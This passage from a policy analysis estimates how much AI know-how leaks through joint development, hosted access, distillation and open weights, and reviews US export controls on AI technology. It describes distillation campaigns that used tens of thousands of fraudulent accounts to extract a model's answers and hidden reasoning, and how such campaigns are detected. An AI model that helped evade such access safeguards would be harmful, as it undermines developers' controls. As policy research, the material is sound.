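All these assets are worth more if the developer's internal work is well ahead of its public models. The evidence from 2026 points to a lead of months. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that when METR published its report on 5 November, Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. The oldest was therefore at least three months old. *'Stop training new models'* (Business Today), which summarises an Axios report, describes the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones but gives no scores.

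In April 2026 Anthropic published results for an earlier case, Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public and offered to selected partners. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) compares its scores with those of released models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, Mythos Preview scored 77.8 per cent, against 53.4 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On problems from the US mathematical olympiad it scored 97.6, against 42.3 for Opus 4.6 and 95.2 for GPT-5.4, so an unreleased model can be far ahead of its maker's public model but only slightly ahead of a rival's.

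The title of one analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, indicates the size of the overall jump. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said the details were too sensitive to publish. A partner who worked with the researchers would have learned something that no customer could work out from the scores.

A second gap, between closed models and the best ones that anyone can download, limits how long stolen or shared weights give their holder an advantage. Epoch AI puts this gap at an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The National Law Review reports that US government evaluators placed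 DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026 and, in July, judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. These lags are all measured from one release to another, so weights from an unreleased model would keep their value longer, by however many months the developer holds the model back.

### What a year of better methods is worth

Researchers compare shared know-how with shared chips in terms of effective computing power, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given score, adopting it is as good as doubling the number of chips.

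Epoch AI's post gathers the published estimates of how fast this efficiency grows. For pre-training, the central estimates range from 3 times a year, in a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, to about 20. The post's best guess for all training is 10 times a year, with 80 per cent confidence that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though it acknowledges that these numbers could easily change. Developers seldom disclose how much computing they use, so researchers fit these trends to few data points. Some estimates also assume that every laboratory is equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false.

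Controlled experiments give lower rates. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, data and model design together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about 2.1 a year for 2012 to 2023, based on tests of small models projected to larger ones. Both figures leave out post-training, the source of many recent gains, so a factor of 10 a year is the better central value for a partnership today. The lower figures may well apply to a partner that learns only about pre-training.

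### A partner eight months behind

A hypothetical partner is eight months behind the leader in know-how and has a tenth of its computing power. Effective computing power is E = A × C, where A is the efficiency of the methods and C is the computing power. Both A and C are set to 1 for the leader.

At a tenfold improvement each year, an eight-month lead in know-how multiplies effective computing power by 10^(8/12), or about 4.6. The partner's A is therefore 1/4.6. Its C is 0.1, so its effective computing power is about 2.2 per cent of the leader's. If the leader shares everything it knows, the partner's A rises to 1 and its effective computing power rises to 10 per cent of the leader's.

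With the gift, the partner has the leader's new methods but still only a tenth of its chips. The partner can now train as if it had 46 per cent of the leader's chips and still used its old methods, but this figure makes the gain easy to overstate because the leader uses the new methods too. With its chips fixed, the partner needs another twelve months of progress in methods to match the leader's present model, compared with twenty without the gift. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress, and in every row the gift brings the partner to 10 per cent of the leader's effective compute.

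| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | What eight months of know-how are worth | Partner's share before the gift | Progress needed to offset a tenfold shortage of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.4 times | 7.4% | 61 months |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.6 times | 6.1% | 37 months |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 times | 4.8% | 25 months |
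| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 4.6 times | 2.2% | 12 months |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, top of range | 13.6 times | 0.7% | 7 months |

The faster methods improve, the more know-how matters compared with chips. Sharing know-how removes eight months from the total delay in both cases, but that delay is 69 months if methods improve by a factor of 1.57 a year and 15 months if they improve by a factor of 50.

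Recent evidence favours the faster rates, at least inside Anthropic. METR found that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with much uncertainty.

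If total progress doubles while computing grows as before, all the extra progress must come from efficiency. If computing had been growing fourfold a year, roughly the field's average, and efficiency threefold, effective computing power would have been growing twelvefold. Fitting two years of that progress into one would mean 144-fold growth, and dividing by the fourfold growth in computing leaves a 36-fold efficiency gain a year. At that rate, eight months of know-how would be worth about an 11-fold gain in efficiency. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that Anthropic's computing followed the average and that its capability index rises steadily with each doubling of effective computing power.

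Real followers have caught up faster than the twenty months in the example. The best open-weight models trail by four to ten months, and DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months while using less training compute. Epoch AI points to fast progress in methods and possibly a lot of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Followers also buy more chips over time, whereas the calculation holds the partner's chips fixed. The twenty-month estimate therefore applies to a partner that learns only from its own work and from what becomes common knowledge.

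### Weights once, the recipe once, or continuing work

What the partner keeps depends on the form of the gift. The next table follows the same partner for a year. It assumes that methods improve tenfold a year, that the partner would otherwise stay eight months behind, and that its computing power stays at a tenth of the leader's. Keeping that share is expensive, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that frontier development costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. The percentages show the partner's effective computing power for training its own models, relative to the leader's.

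| Gift | At once | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Finished weights, once | 2.2%, plus the leader's current model | 2.2%, plus a model 4 months old | 2.2%, plus a model 8 months old | 2.2%, plus a model 12 months old |
| Recipe, once | 10% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Continuing collaboration | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Finished weights give the partner the largest immediate gain, because it could not have trained that model itself for many months. They help it least in building the next model, apart from what it can learn by using the current one as a teacher or research assistant. Within four to ten months of the model's release, the partner could probably download an equally capable one.

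The recipe, by contrast, gives the partner nothing until it has trained a model. Training takes weeks or months, which uses up part of the short time in which the recipe is ahead of common knowledge. By the eighth month the partner would have known everything in it anyway. In practice the gain may fade more slowly, because a good team will improve on what it received and will keep the models it trained in the meantime.

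Continuing collaboration keeps the partner's methods level with the leader's for as long as it lasts. If it ends, the advantage fades over the next eight months, as the recipe's does, unless the partner's staff have also learned how the leader finds its improvements. If they have, and the partner then stays six months behind instead of eight, it keeps a gain of 10^(2/12), or about 1.5 times, in every later year. This is the only permanent gain in the example, and it comes from the kind of teaching that the Bucy Report recommended controlling.

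### When know-how needs scale

The calculation treats know-how and computing power as separate factors that a partner can multiply together. Gundlach and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt this. They first undid recent improvements to a small model, one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but the actual combined gain was 7.9 times. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as they used more computing power.

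At 2023 computing budgets, all the changes studied are projected to make training about 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM. Two changes, the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both help more at larger scale, so small developers gained far less from the same decade of discoveries.

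In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute. A partner already at that limit would gain nothing from the leader's algorithms until it bought more chips.

The experiments suggest a milder effect for a partner with a tenth of the leader's computing. In Epoch AI's figures from the study, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so thirty times more computing made the advantage about four times larger. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the computing gets a little under two-fifths of the advantage. If all eight months of missing know-how depended on scale this strongly, sharing it would multiply the partner's effective computing power by about 1.8 instead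 of 4.6. The partner would rise from 2.2 per cent of the leader's level to about 3.8 per cent, rather than to 10 per cent.

It is uncertain whether the same slope holds at the frontier. The largest runs in these experiments used about 10^18 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results by several more powers of ten. The largest run in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment used 10^19. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a frontier run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. A partner with a tenth as many chips would be small beside the leader, but could still train at 10^26 operations, ten million times the size of the podcast's largest run.

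A second problem is that the partner already has the two changes that mattered most, because their inventors published them, so averages over a decade are a poor guide to what any particular eight months of secrets are worth. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress came in rare large jumps separated by long periods of minor refinement. A partner that joins during a quiet period may gain almost nothing, while one that had joined Anthropic's team before Mythos Preview might have gained far more than the average.

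Scale also affects who can discover a method. An idea that helps only in large runs looks unpromising in small tests, so a developer with few chips will probably discard it. The leader's records would show the partner that such an idea works at scale, even if the partner couldn't yet use it. The records would become useful once the partner finished a large data centre, provided the methods weren't common knowledge by then.

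## What access to a model gives away

A customer who only uses a finished model never sees the recipes, test records and half-trained weights that a partner in a joint project can see. If that customer learns nothing about building AI, a government can guard development closely and allow product exports, as the Bucy Report advised. But a language model produces text and code, which people also use to build models. A user can train another model on its answers or use it for AI research.

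### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers devised the technique in 2015 for recognising images and speech, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. Given a photograph of a wolf, the teacher might assign 0.70 to "wolf", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.05 to "cat", whereas a human label would record only "wolf". Training adjusts the student to minimize −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's. This sum is smallest when q equals p, so the student learns from a single photograph that wolves look much more like dogs than like cats.

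Customers of a hosted language model usually receive only text, without the full list of probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. Someone distilling the model sends it many prompts, discards the bad answers and uses the rest as worked examples in another model's post-training. Toner describes this as a common way to make training data. Developers routinely do it with their own models. Google's fast Gemini Flash models, for example, learn from larger Gemini models.

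The distiller doesn't need to know how the developer trained the teacher, and the teacher's answers reveal little about that. Models trained in many different ways could give the same correct answer to a chemistry question, and the answer doesn't show which data the developer threw away or which experiments failed. The student picks up the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of question the distiller asks. Toner told the senators that distillation can't steal a whole model but can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own work.

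Some requests do give the distiller part of a recipe. It can have the teacher grade the student's answers instead of building its own grading system. It can also have the teacher write thousands of tasks for the student to practise on by trial and reward. These requests provide the data and the scoring, but not the experience the distiller would need to decide what to ask for next.

### The disclosures of 2025 and 2026

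According to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek in 2025 of distilling its models, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had counted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributed them to three Chinese developers.

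| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning, use of tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers, which produced step-by-step examples for training. Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A distiller evidently values continuing access, just as a partner in joint development would.

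In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). In July, the White House alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3. OpenAI also traced a July attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning to a core group it associated with Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports OpenAI's figures, including up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, so those requests could only have helped a later model.

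In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that none responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but didn't accuse Beijing of directing them.

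The attributions come from the accusers, who have a commercial or political interest in them. Anthropic's are fairly specific because it matched account data to individual researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. American companies disagree about how to respond. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter that defended distillation as an essential technique and asked for targeted remedies against unlawful extraction. Nvidia has its own interest, because it sells chips to companies that train models.

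### How much distillation helps

The three agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Toner had been more cautious in April. She thought it was unclear from public information how large a role distillation played, and unlikely that it was the only or even the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind. She pointed to their genuine innovation and to other leaks, such as a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications that exposed how the company develops its technology.

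The quantities involved support part of Toner's view. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words). Pre-training uses trillions of words, roughly a thousand times as many. Distilled answers on that scale can't replace pre-training, so most of their benefit probably comes in post-training, where a smaller amount of good data makes a large difference. They may still save a lot of money. According to the advisory, DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

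Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but later hoped to finish it by the end of the year. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed person who said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for this delay of about a month. The article also reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all overseas computing power. These are anonymous accounts of plans, but they suggest that chips matter considerably more than access to a model to distill.

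Anthropic argues that distillation and chip controls are connected, because distilling at scale takes advanced chips. The company has long supported chip controls, so this conclusion supports a policy it already favored. The argument is sound on this narrow point, since training a student model takes computing power wherever the examples come from.

The Bucy Report found that engineers could rarely discover how a product was made by taking it apart. This is still literally true of AI, because distilling a model doesn't reveal its training recipe. But in the industries that Bucy's panels studied, a company couldn't make the product without the method, whereas a distiller can make a roughly comparable model by its own method, using the original model's answers as training data.

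When access is hosted, the developer can still respond to unauthorised distillation. Anthropic looks for very large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow skill, because a single prompt usually looks innocent. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Michigan Public (2026) that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary use would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". An approved partner would be even harder to catch, because it would need no false accounts and its contract might give it good reason to send millions of similar requests.

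### Models that do research

Distillation gives the follower training material. A model that can do AI research could also help with the follower's own experiments, which makes the line between using a system and learning to build one less clear. Bucy's panels thought people learn a technology by asking questions repeatedly, and a capable model can answer those questions at any hour. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says that a foreign adversary could gain an "on-demand technical consultant".

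Testers at the Law Reform Institute have shown that models can pass on sensitive technical knowledge. They asked models from four American developers plain questions about weapons, and every model produced information that would probably fall under US arms export rules in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right.

Something similar is already happening with AI development inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes office hours that teams have held for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen as researchers take such problems to AI agents, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. A partner with the same agents could get some of this help without meeting OpenAI's engineers, but not all of it, because OpenAI's agents work inside OpenAI's code and infrastructure and the partner's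 agents would have access only to the partner's.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often its agents finish research tasks unaided. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the figures don't measure ability alone.

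The agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of jobs launching them and 25 per cent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. A Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives a rate of 29 per cent for building the environments used to train and test models. A partner that wanted good training environments would still do much better obtaining OpenAI's than having an agent build them.

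People also still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. They said they had developed some ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One researcher said their own idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

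A survey in OpenAI's November report allows a rough estimate of the value of early access. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. A team that accepts this trade regards 70 units of computing with agents as equal to 100 without them, so the agents are worth about as much as multiplying the team's computing by 1.43 (1/0.7).

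If a partner received an unreleased agent three months before everyone else, and its research sped up by the full 43 per cent, it would do about 4.3 months' work in those three months. If methods improve tenfold a year, the rate used earlier, the extra 1.3 months would multiply the partner's effective computing power by 10^(1.3/12), or about 1.3. At the same rate, eight months of the leader's know-how would multiply it by 4.6.

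Even 1.3 is probably too high for today's agents. The surveyed researchers valued frontier agents as a whole, but a partner could already use public agents and would gain only the difference between those and the unreleased one. Adding computing power also speeds up research less than proportionally. But an unguarded version might be worth more than the survey implies if the public version has safeguards against helping with AI development, as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 does. The value would also rise quickly if agents began to supply the central research ideas.

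Using such agents takes money and skill. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, so a partner with a hundred researchers working the same way would spend $240,000 a day. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people must correct. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A weak team may therefore gain less from an agent than a strong team would, even though it has more to learn.

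When access to a hosted agent ends, the partner loses the agent unless it holds the weights. It still keeps the code the agent wrote, the results of the agent's experiments and whatever its staff learned while checking the agent's work.

### Open weights as the limiting case

An open-weight release makes the model available to everyone, with no need for a relationship with its developer. Users can query it without limit or supervision, remove its safeguards and retrain it. They can also read the full list of probabilities behind each word, which allows the original, more informative form of distillation. The developer cannot stop them, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) takes this loss of control as the starting point for policy.

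Open weights also reveal a model's design. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. They are divided among 896 specialised sub-networks, and the model uses 16 of these for each token. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, so running the model requires a costly cluster of chips. The design and the weights still don't show how Moonshot chose its data or kept the training run stable.

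Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. It gained a strong base model without paying for pre-training, but using that model gave it no practice in pre-training. Few of the many users of open models have gone on to build frontier models. This fits the view that access to a finished model gives users little ability to build one, though a shortage of chips would have held most of them back anyway.

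How much an open release gives away also depends on how capable the open models are. The British and American government institutes that tested K3 in July found it well behind on writing attacks against Chrome's code engine, as described earlier. They also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, the open-weight GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that K3 could break into a well-guarded company.

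K3 looks much closer to the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Moonshot reports 93.5 per cent for K3, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 falls short on hacking. This is plausible, because public versions of the American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a distiller could collect few examples. But GPQA can't show that K3 has caught up outside hacking, because the test barely separates any of these models. GLM-5.2 scores 91.2 on it, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

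The gap in hacking may have closed quickly after July. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that by the end of September Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic had published results for the first Mythos model in April, so by Anthropic's own account a Chinese developer matched it in less than six months. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models lag by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is only slightly longer.

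### Measuring the difference

For now, using AI through hosted access remains reasonably distinct from learning to build it, provided the developer can detect bulk extraction and people still choose which experiments to run. The distinction is weaker for a partner allowed to train on the model's outputs, and weaker still for one that holds the weights of a model able to do research. Existing evidence isn't enough to determine how much weaker, because the companies accused of distillation also have talented researchers, smuggled or rented chips, and a large published literature to draw on.

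A developer could measure the effect of distillation in-house by post-training one of its older base models twice with the same staff and computing power. One run would use no teacher model, and the other would use 3.4 million exchanges with the developer's newest model, the number Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. The difference in scores on private tests, written after the exchanges ended, would show how much a distillation campaign of that size improves a model.

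Measuring how much a team learns from a research agent would take longer. Three teams of similar skill could start with the same model and chips. One would use public agents, another an unreleased agent, and the third would work with the developer's staff. After six months, each team would train a new model without that help. If the team that had used the unreleased agent did nearly as well as the team that had worked with the staff, it would have learned almost as much from the agent as the other team did from the staff.

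## How export law treats technology under development

A partner learns more about building AI from a developer's staff than from a finished model, so a law meant to protect lead time would regulate teaching partners to build AI more strictly than letting them use it. American export law can restrict such teaching because it counts a conversation as an export, but it rarely does so for AI. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mostly control information about items on the government's list, which has had no entry for general-purpose AI models since 19 November 2026. An American developer can therefore usually explain an unreleased training method to a foreign partner without a licence.

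### From listed item to licence

A developer planning joint work has to determine whether the work involves a controlled item, whether the information it would share is "required" for that item, whether a foreign person would receive that information, and whether an exclusion applies.

In most AI cases, the analysis ends with the search for a listed item. A technology entry on the Commerce Control List normally refers back to an entry for equipment, materials or software. For example, the list covers certain precise machine tools, and separate entries cover the technology for developing and producing them.

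The word "required" narrows the control further, to the part of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for the performance that put the item on the list. If a machine tool is listed because of its accuracy, required technology includes a method of correcting for heat expansion but not advice on painting the housing. A training recipe can't meet this test unless an entry on the list sets a performance level for models.

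Unfinished technology is not exempt, since "development" includes "all stages prior to serial production". The examples that the University of Montana reproduces from the EAR include design research, design concepts and the testing of prototypes. Trials on small models and a half-finished training run would easily fit. The EAR can thus control an early sketch of a listed machine while leaving uncontrolled the complete instructions for making the world's best AI model.

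BIS's *Part 772*, which contains the EAR's definitions, draws a distinction similar to the Bucy Report's between receiving a design and learning how to design. "Build-to-print" technology lets a capable manufacturer make a part from drawings without learning the design method or the detailed manufacturing know-how. AI has no close equivalent, because a partner that receives editable training code also receives the design. The code shows every design choice, though not the reasons for it.

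Entries for related items cover little of the technology that has no entry of its own. For example, code that runs a training job across controlled chips generally does not count as technology for the "use" of those chips. The EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS generally requires information to cover all six. BIS can add an item quickly through a temporary series of entries, as it did in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images.

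BIS labels unlisted items EAR99. Exporting them still requires a licence for embargoed countries, for certain foreign companies and for some weapons and military-intelligence uses. Separate rules restrict how Americans may support such uses anywhere in the world. An American engineer who helped a Chinese military-intelligence agency train a model could break those rules without sharing any listed technology.

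If a project does involve a listed item, its staff can easily release technology without meaning to. Giving someone a password or decryption key for controlled files requires the same permission as sending them the files. Giving a foreign partner a login to a shared code repository could therefore require a licence, even if nobody sends the partner any files.

### Research meant for publication

Technology is no longer subject to the EAR once someone publishes it without restriction, whether on a website, in a library or at an open conference. BIS also excludes manuscripts intended for publication when their authors send them to co-authors, reviewers or other researchers. The same goes for material that universities teach in catalogue courses and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

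The last exclusion came out of a dispute in the early 1980s. American officials feared that Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities, and in August 1982 objections from the Defense Department led authors to withdraw about a hundred papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported in *Scientific Communication and National Security* that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but very little of it through open science.

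The Corson panel recommended leaving most university research free and classifying the small part that clearly needed secrecy. In between it allowed for a few grey areas, where lighter controls might make sense if all of these conditions held:

- The technology was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
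- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other friendly sources had equally secure controls.

Unreleased AI methods clearly meet the panel's condition on speed, and many would meet its condition on dual use. The condition on sources is the hardest to meet. Chinese developers trail by months and publish much of what they find, so the United States often remains the only source of a method for just a short time. The panel's conditions therefore make a good case for controlling a recent breakthrough but a weak one for controlling last year's methods.

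President Reagan turned the general principle into policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and officials who need to control such research must classify it. It defined fundamental research "as distinguished from proprietary research and from industrial development". Most of what a frontier developer does today counts as proprietary rather than fundamental.

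The current EAR definition of fundamental research covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. The definition doesn't mention universities, so research at a company laboratory can qualify. The 2015 residual network paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory is the kind of work it describes.

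A laboratory that has stopped publishing its training methods can't rely on the fundamental research exclusion for them. BIS counts results as intended for publication only to the extent that the researchers are free to publish. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a paper for confidential information it gave the researchers, or delays it briefly to protect a patent. A developer that withholds papers to keep its methods from competitors restricts publication much more than this. Once it decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR.

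A developer may decide not to publish a method after it has already shared it. For example, a team might discuss a promising method with a visiting academic while it still plans to publish, and three months later its managers might decide that the method is too valuable to publish. The EAR then apply to any further sharing, but the visitor already knows the method.

The exclusion for fundamental research only partly covers joint safety research, because it applies to the results and not to the proprietary technology used to produce them. If a developer shows its private training code to a foreign university so that the two can write a public paper about making models more honest, the code is still subject to the EAR even though the paper is not.

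It is perverse that a developer may publish a training method where anyone can read it, including hostile militaries, while a confidential briefing to one ally counts as an export. The law treats published information differently because there is little use in withholding what everyone already has, and because American courts have treated source code as speech protected by the First Amendment. The difference matters little for now, since a confidential briefing on an unlisted method seldom needs a licence, but it would matter a great deal if the government added training methods to the control list.

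### The rise and removal of the weights control

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the export control list and set worldwide controls on advanced chips. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the entry for weights, 4E091, as a worldwide licensing requirement for certain advanced closed models. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

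A common approximation for the computing used in training is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with a trillion active parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^26.

The entry fit unfinished work poorly. In a run planned for 10^27 operations, copies of the weights saved during the first tenth would have stayed below the threshold. A small model used to prove an important new method would never have reached it. The entry also covered only the weights, so the training recipe was unlisted even while the rule existed.

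Published weights were exempt, as published information generally is. Closed models less capable than the best open-weight model were also exempt, because a buyer who was refused one could download the open-weight model instead. The control would have covered fewer models each time an open-weight developer caught up with closed ones.

The rule also required no licence for deemed exports of weights. A foreign employee could work with a controlled model in California, but the developer would have needed a licence or an exception to send the same file to that employee abroad. Many researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, so a licence requirement for deemed exports could have stopped much of the developers' ordinary work. But the exemption also meant that the rule did not restrict foreign employees from learning how to build the next model.

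The control also reached models made abroad. Under a provision still in BIS's published text in April 2026, American jurisdiction covered weights produced in any facility worldwide that used controlled chips, including weights that someone had since fine-tuned or compressed. A French company training a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission or an exception to export it.

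BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the control remained in the regulations but unenforced until the chip rule of 19 November 2026 deleted it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the 4E091 entry and the provision on foreign-made weights among the removals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule, including worldwide American jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips.

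Until November, an administration that changed its mind could have started enforcing 4E091. Now it would have to write a new entry and decide again whether weights are technology or software. That choice affects foreign staff, because the deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on an individual company, as it did with Anthropic in June.

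### Use from a distance

BIS's traditional view that remote use is not an export rests on three opinions it issued to companies that asked how the rules applied to cloud computing.

The 2009 opinion dealt with rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A customer who uploads a controlled design to a foreign server may still be exporting it, but in that case the exporter is the customer, not the cloud company. In 2011 BIS added that a cloud company doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators merely because they maintain systems holding customers' data. The 2014 opinion applied the same reasoning to software that customers run on the provider's machines without downloading it.

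None of these opinions addressed a program that can write new technical information on request. Letting someone use a hosted model may not be an export of the model, but an answer could still contain controlled technology, as the Law Reform Institute's tests with weapons questions suggest. Joint developers also usually want more than chat access. The opinions don't help if a joint developer's staff can open the training code from abroad, because the staff then receive source code.

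In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill, which has not become law, would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology over a network. BIS had lobbied for it, apparently believing that it needed the new power. Because the control list has no entry for models, the bill would at first mainly affect rented chips.

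### Training for Chinese companies on rented chips

BIS went ahead with its November rule without the Act. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in places such as Malaysia.

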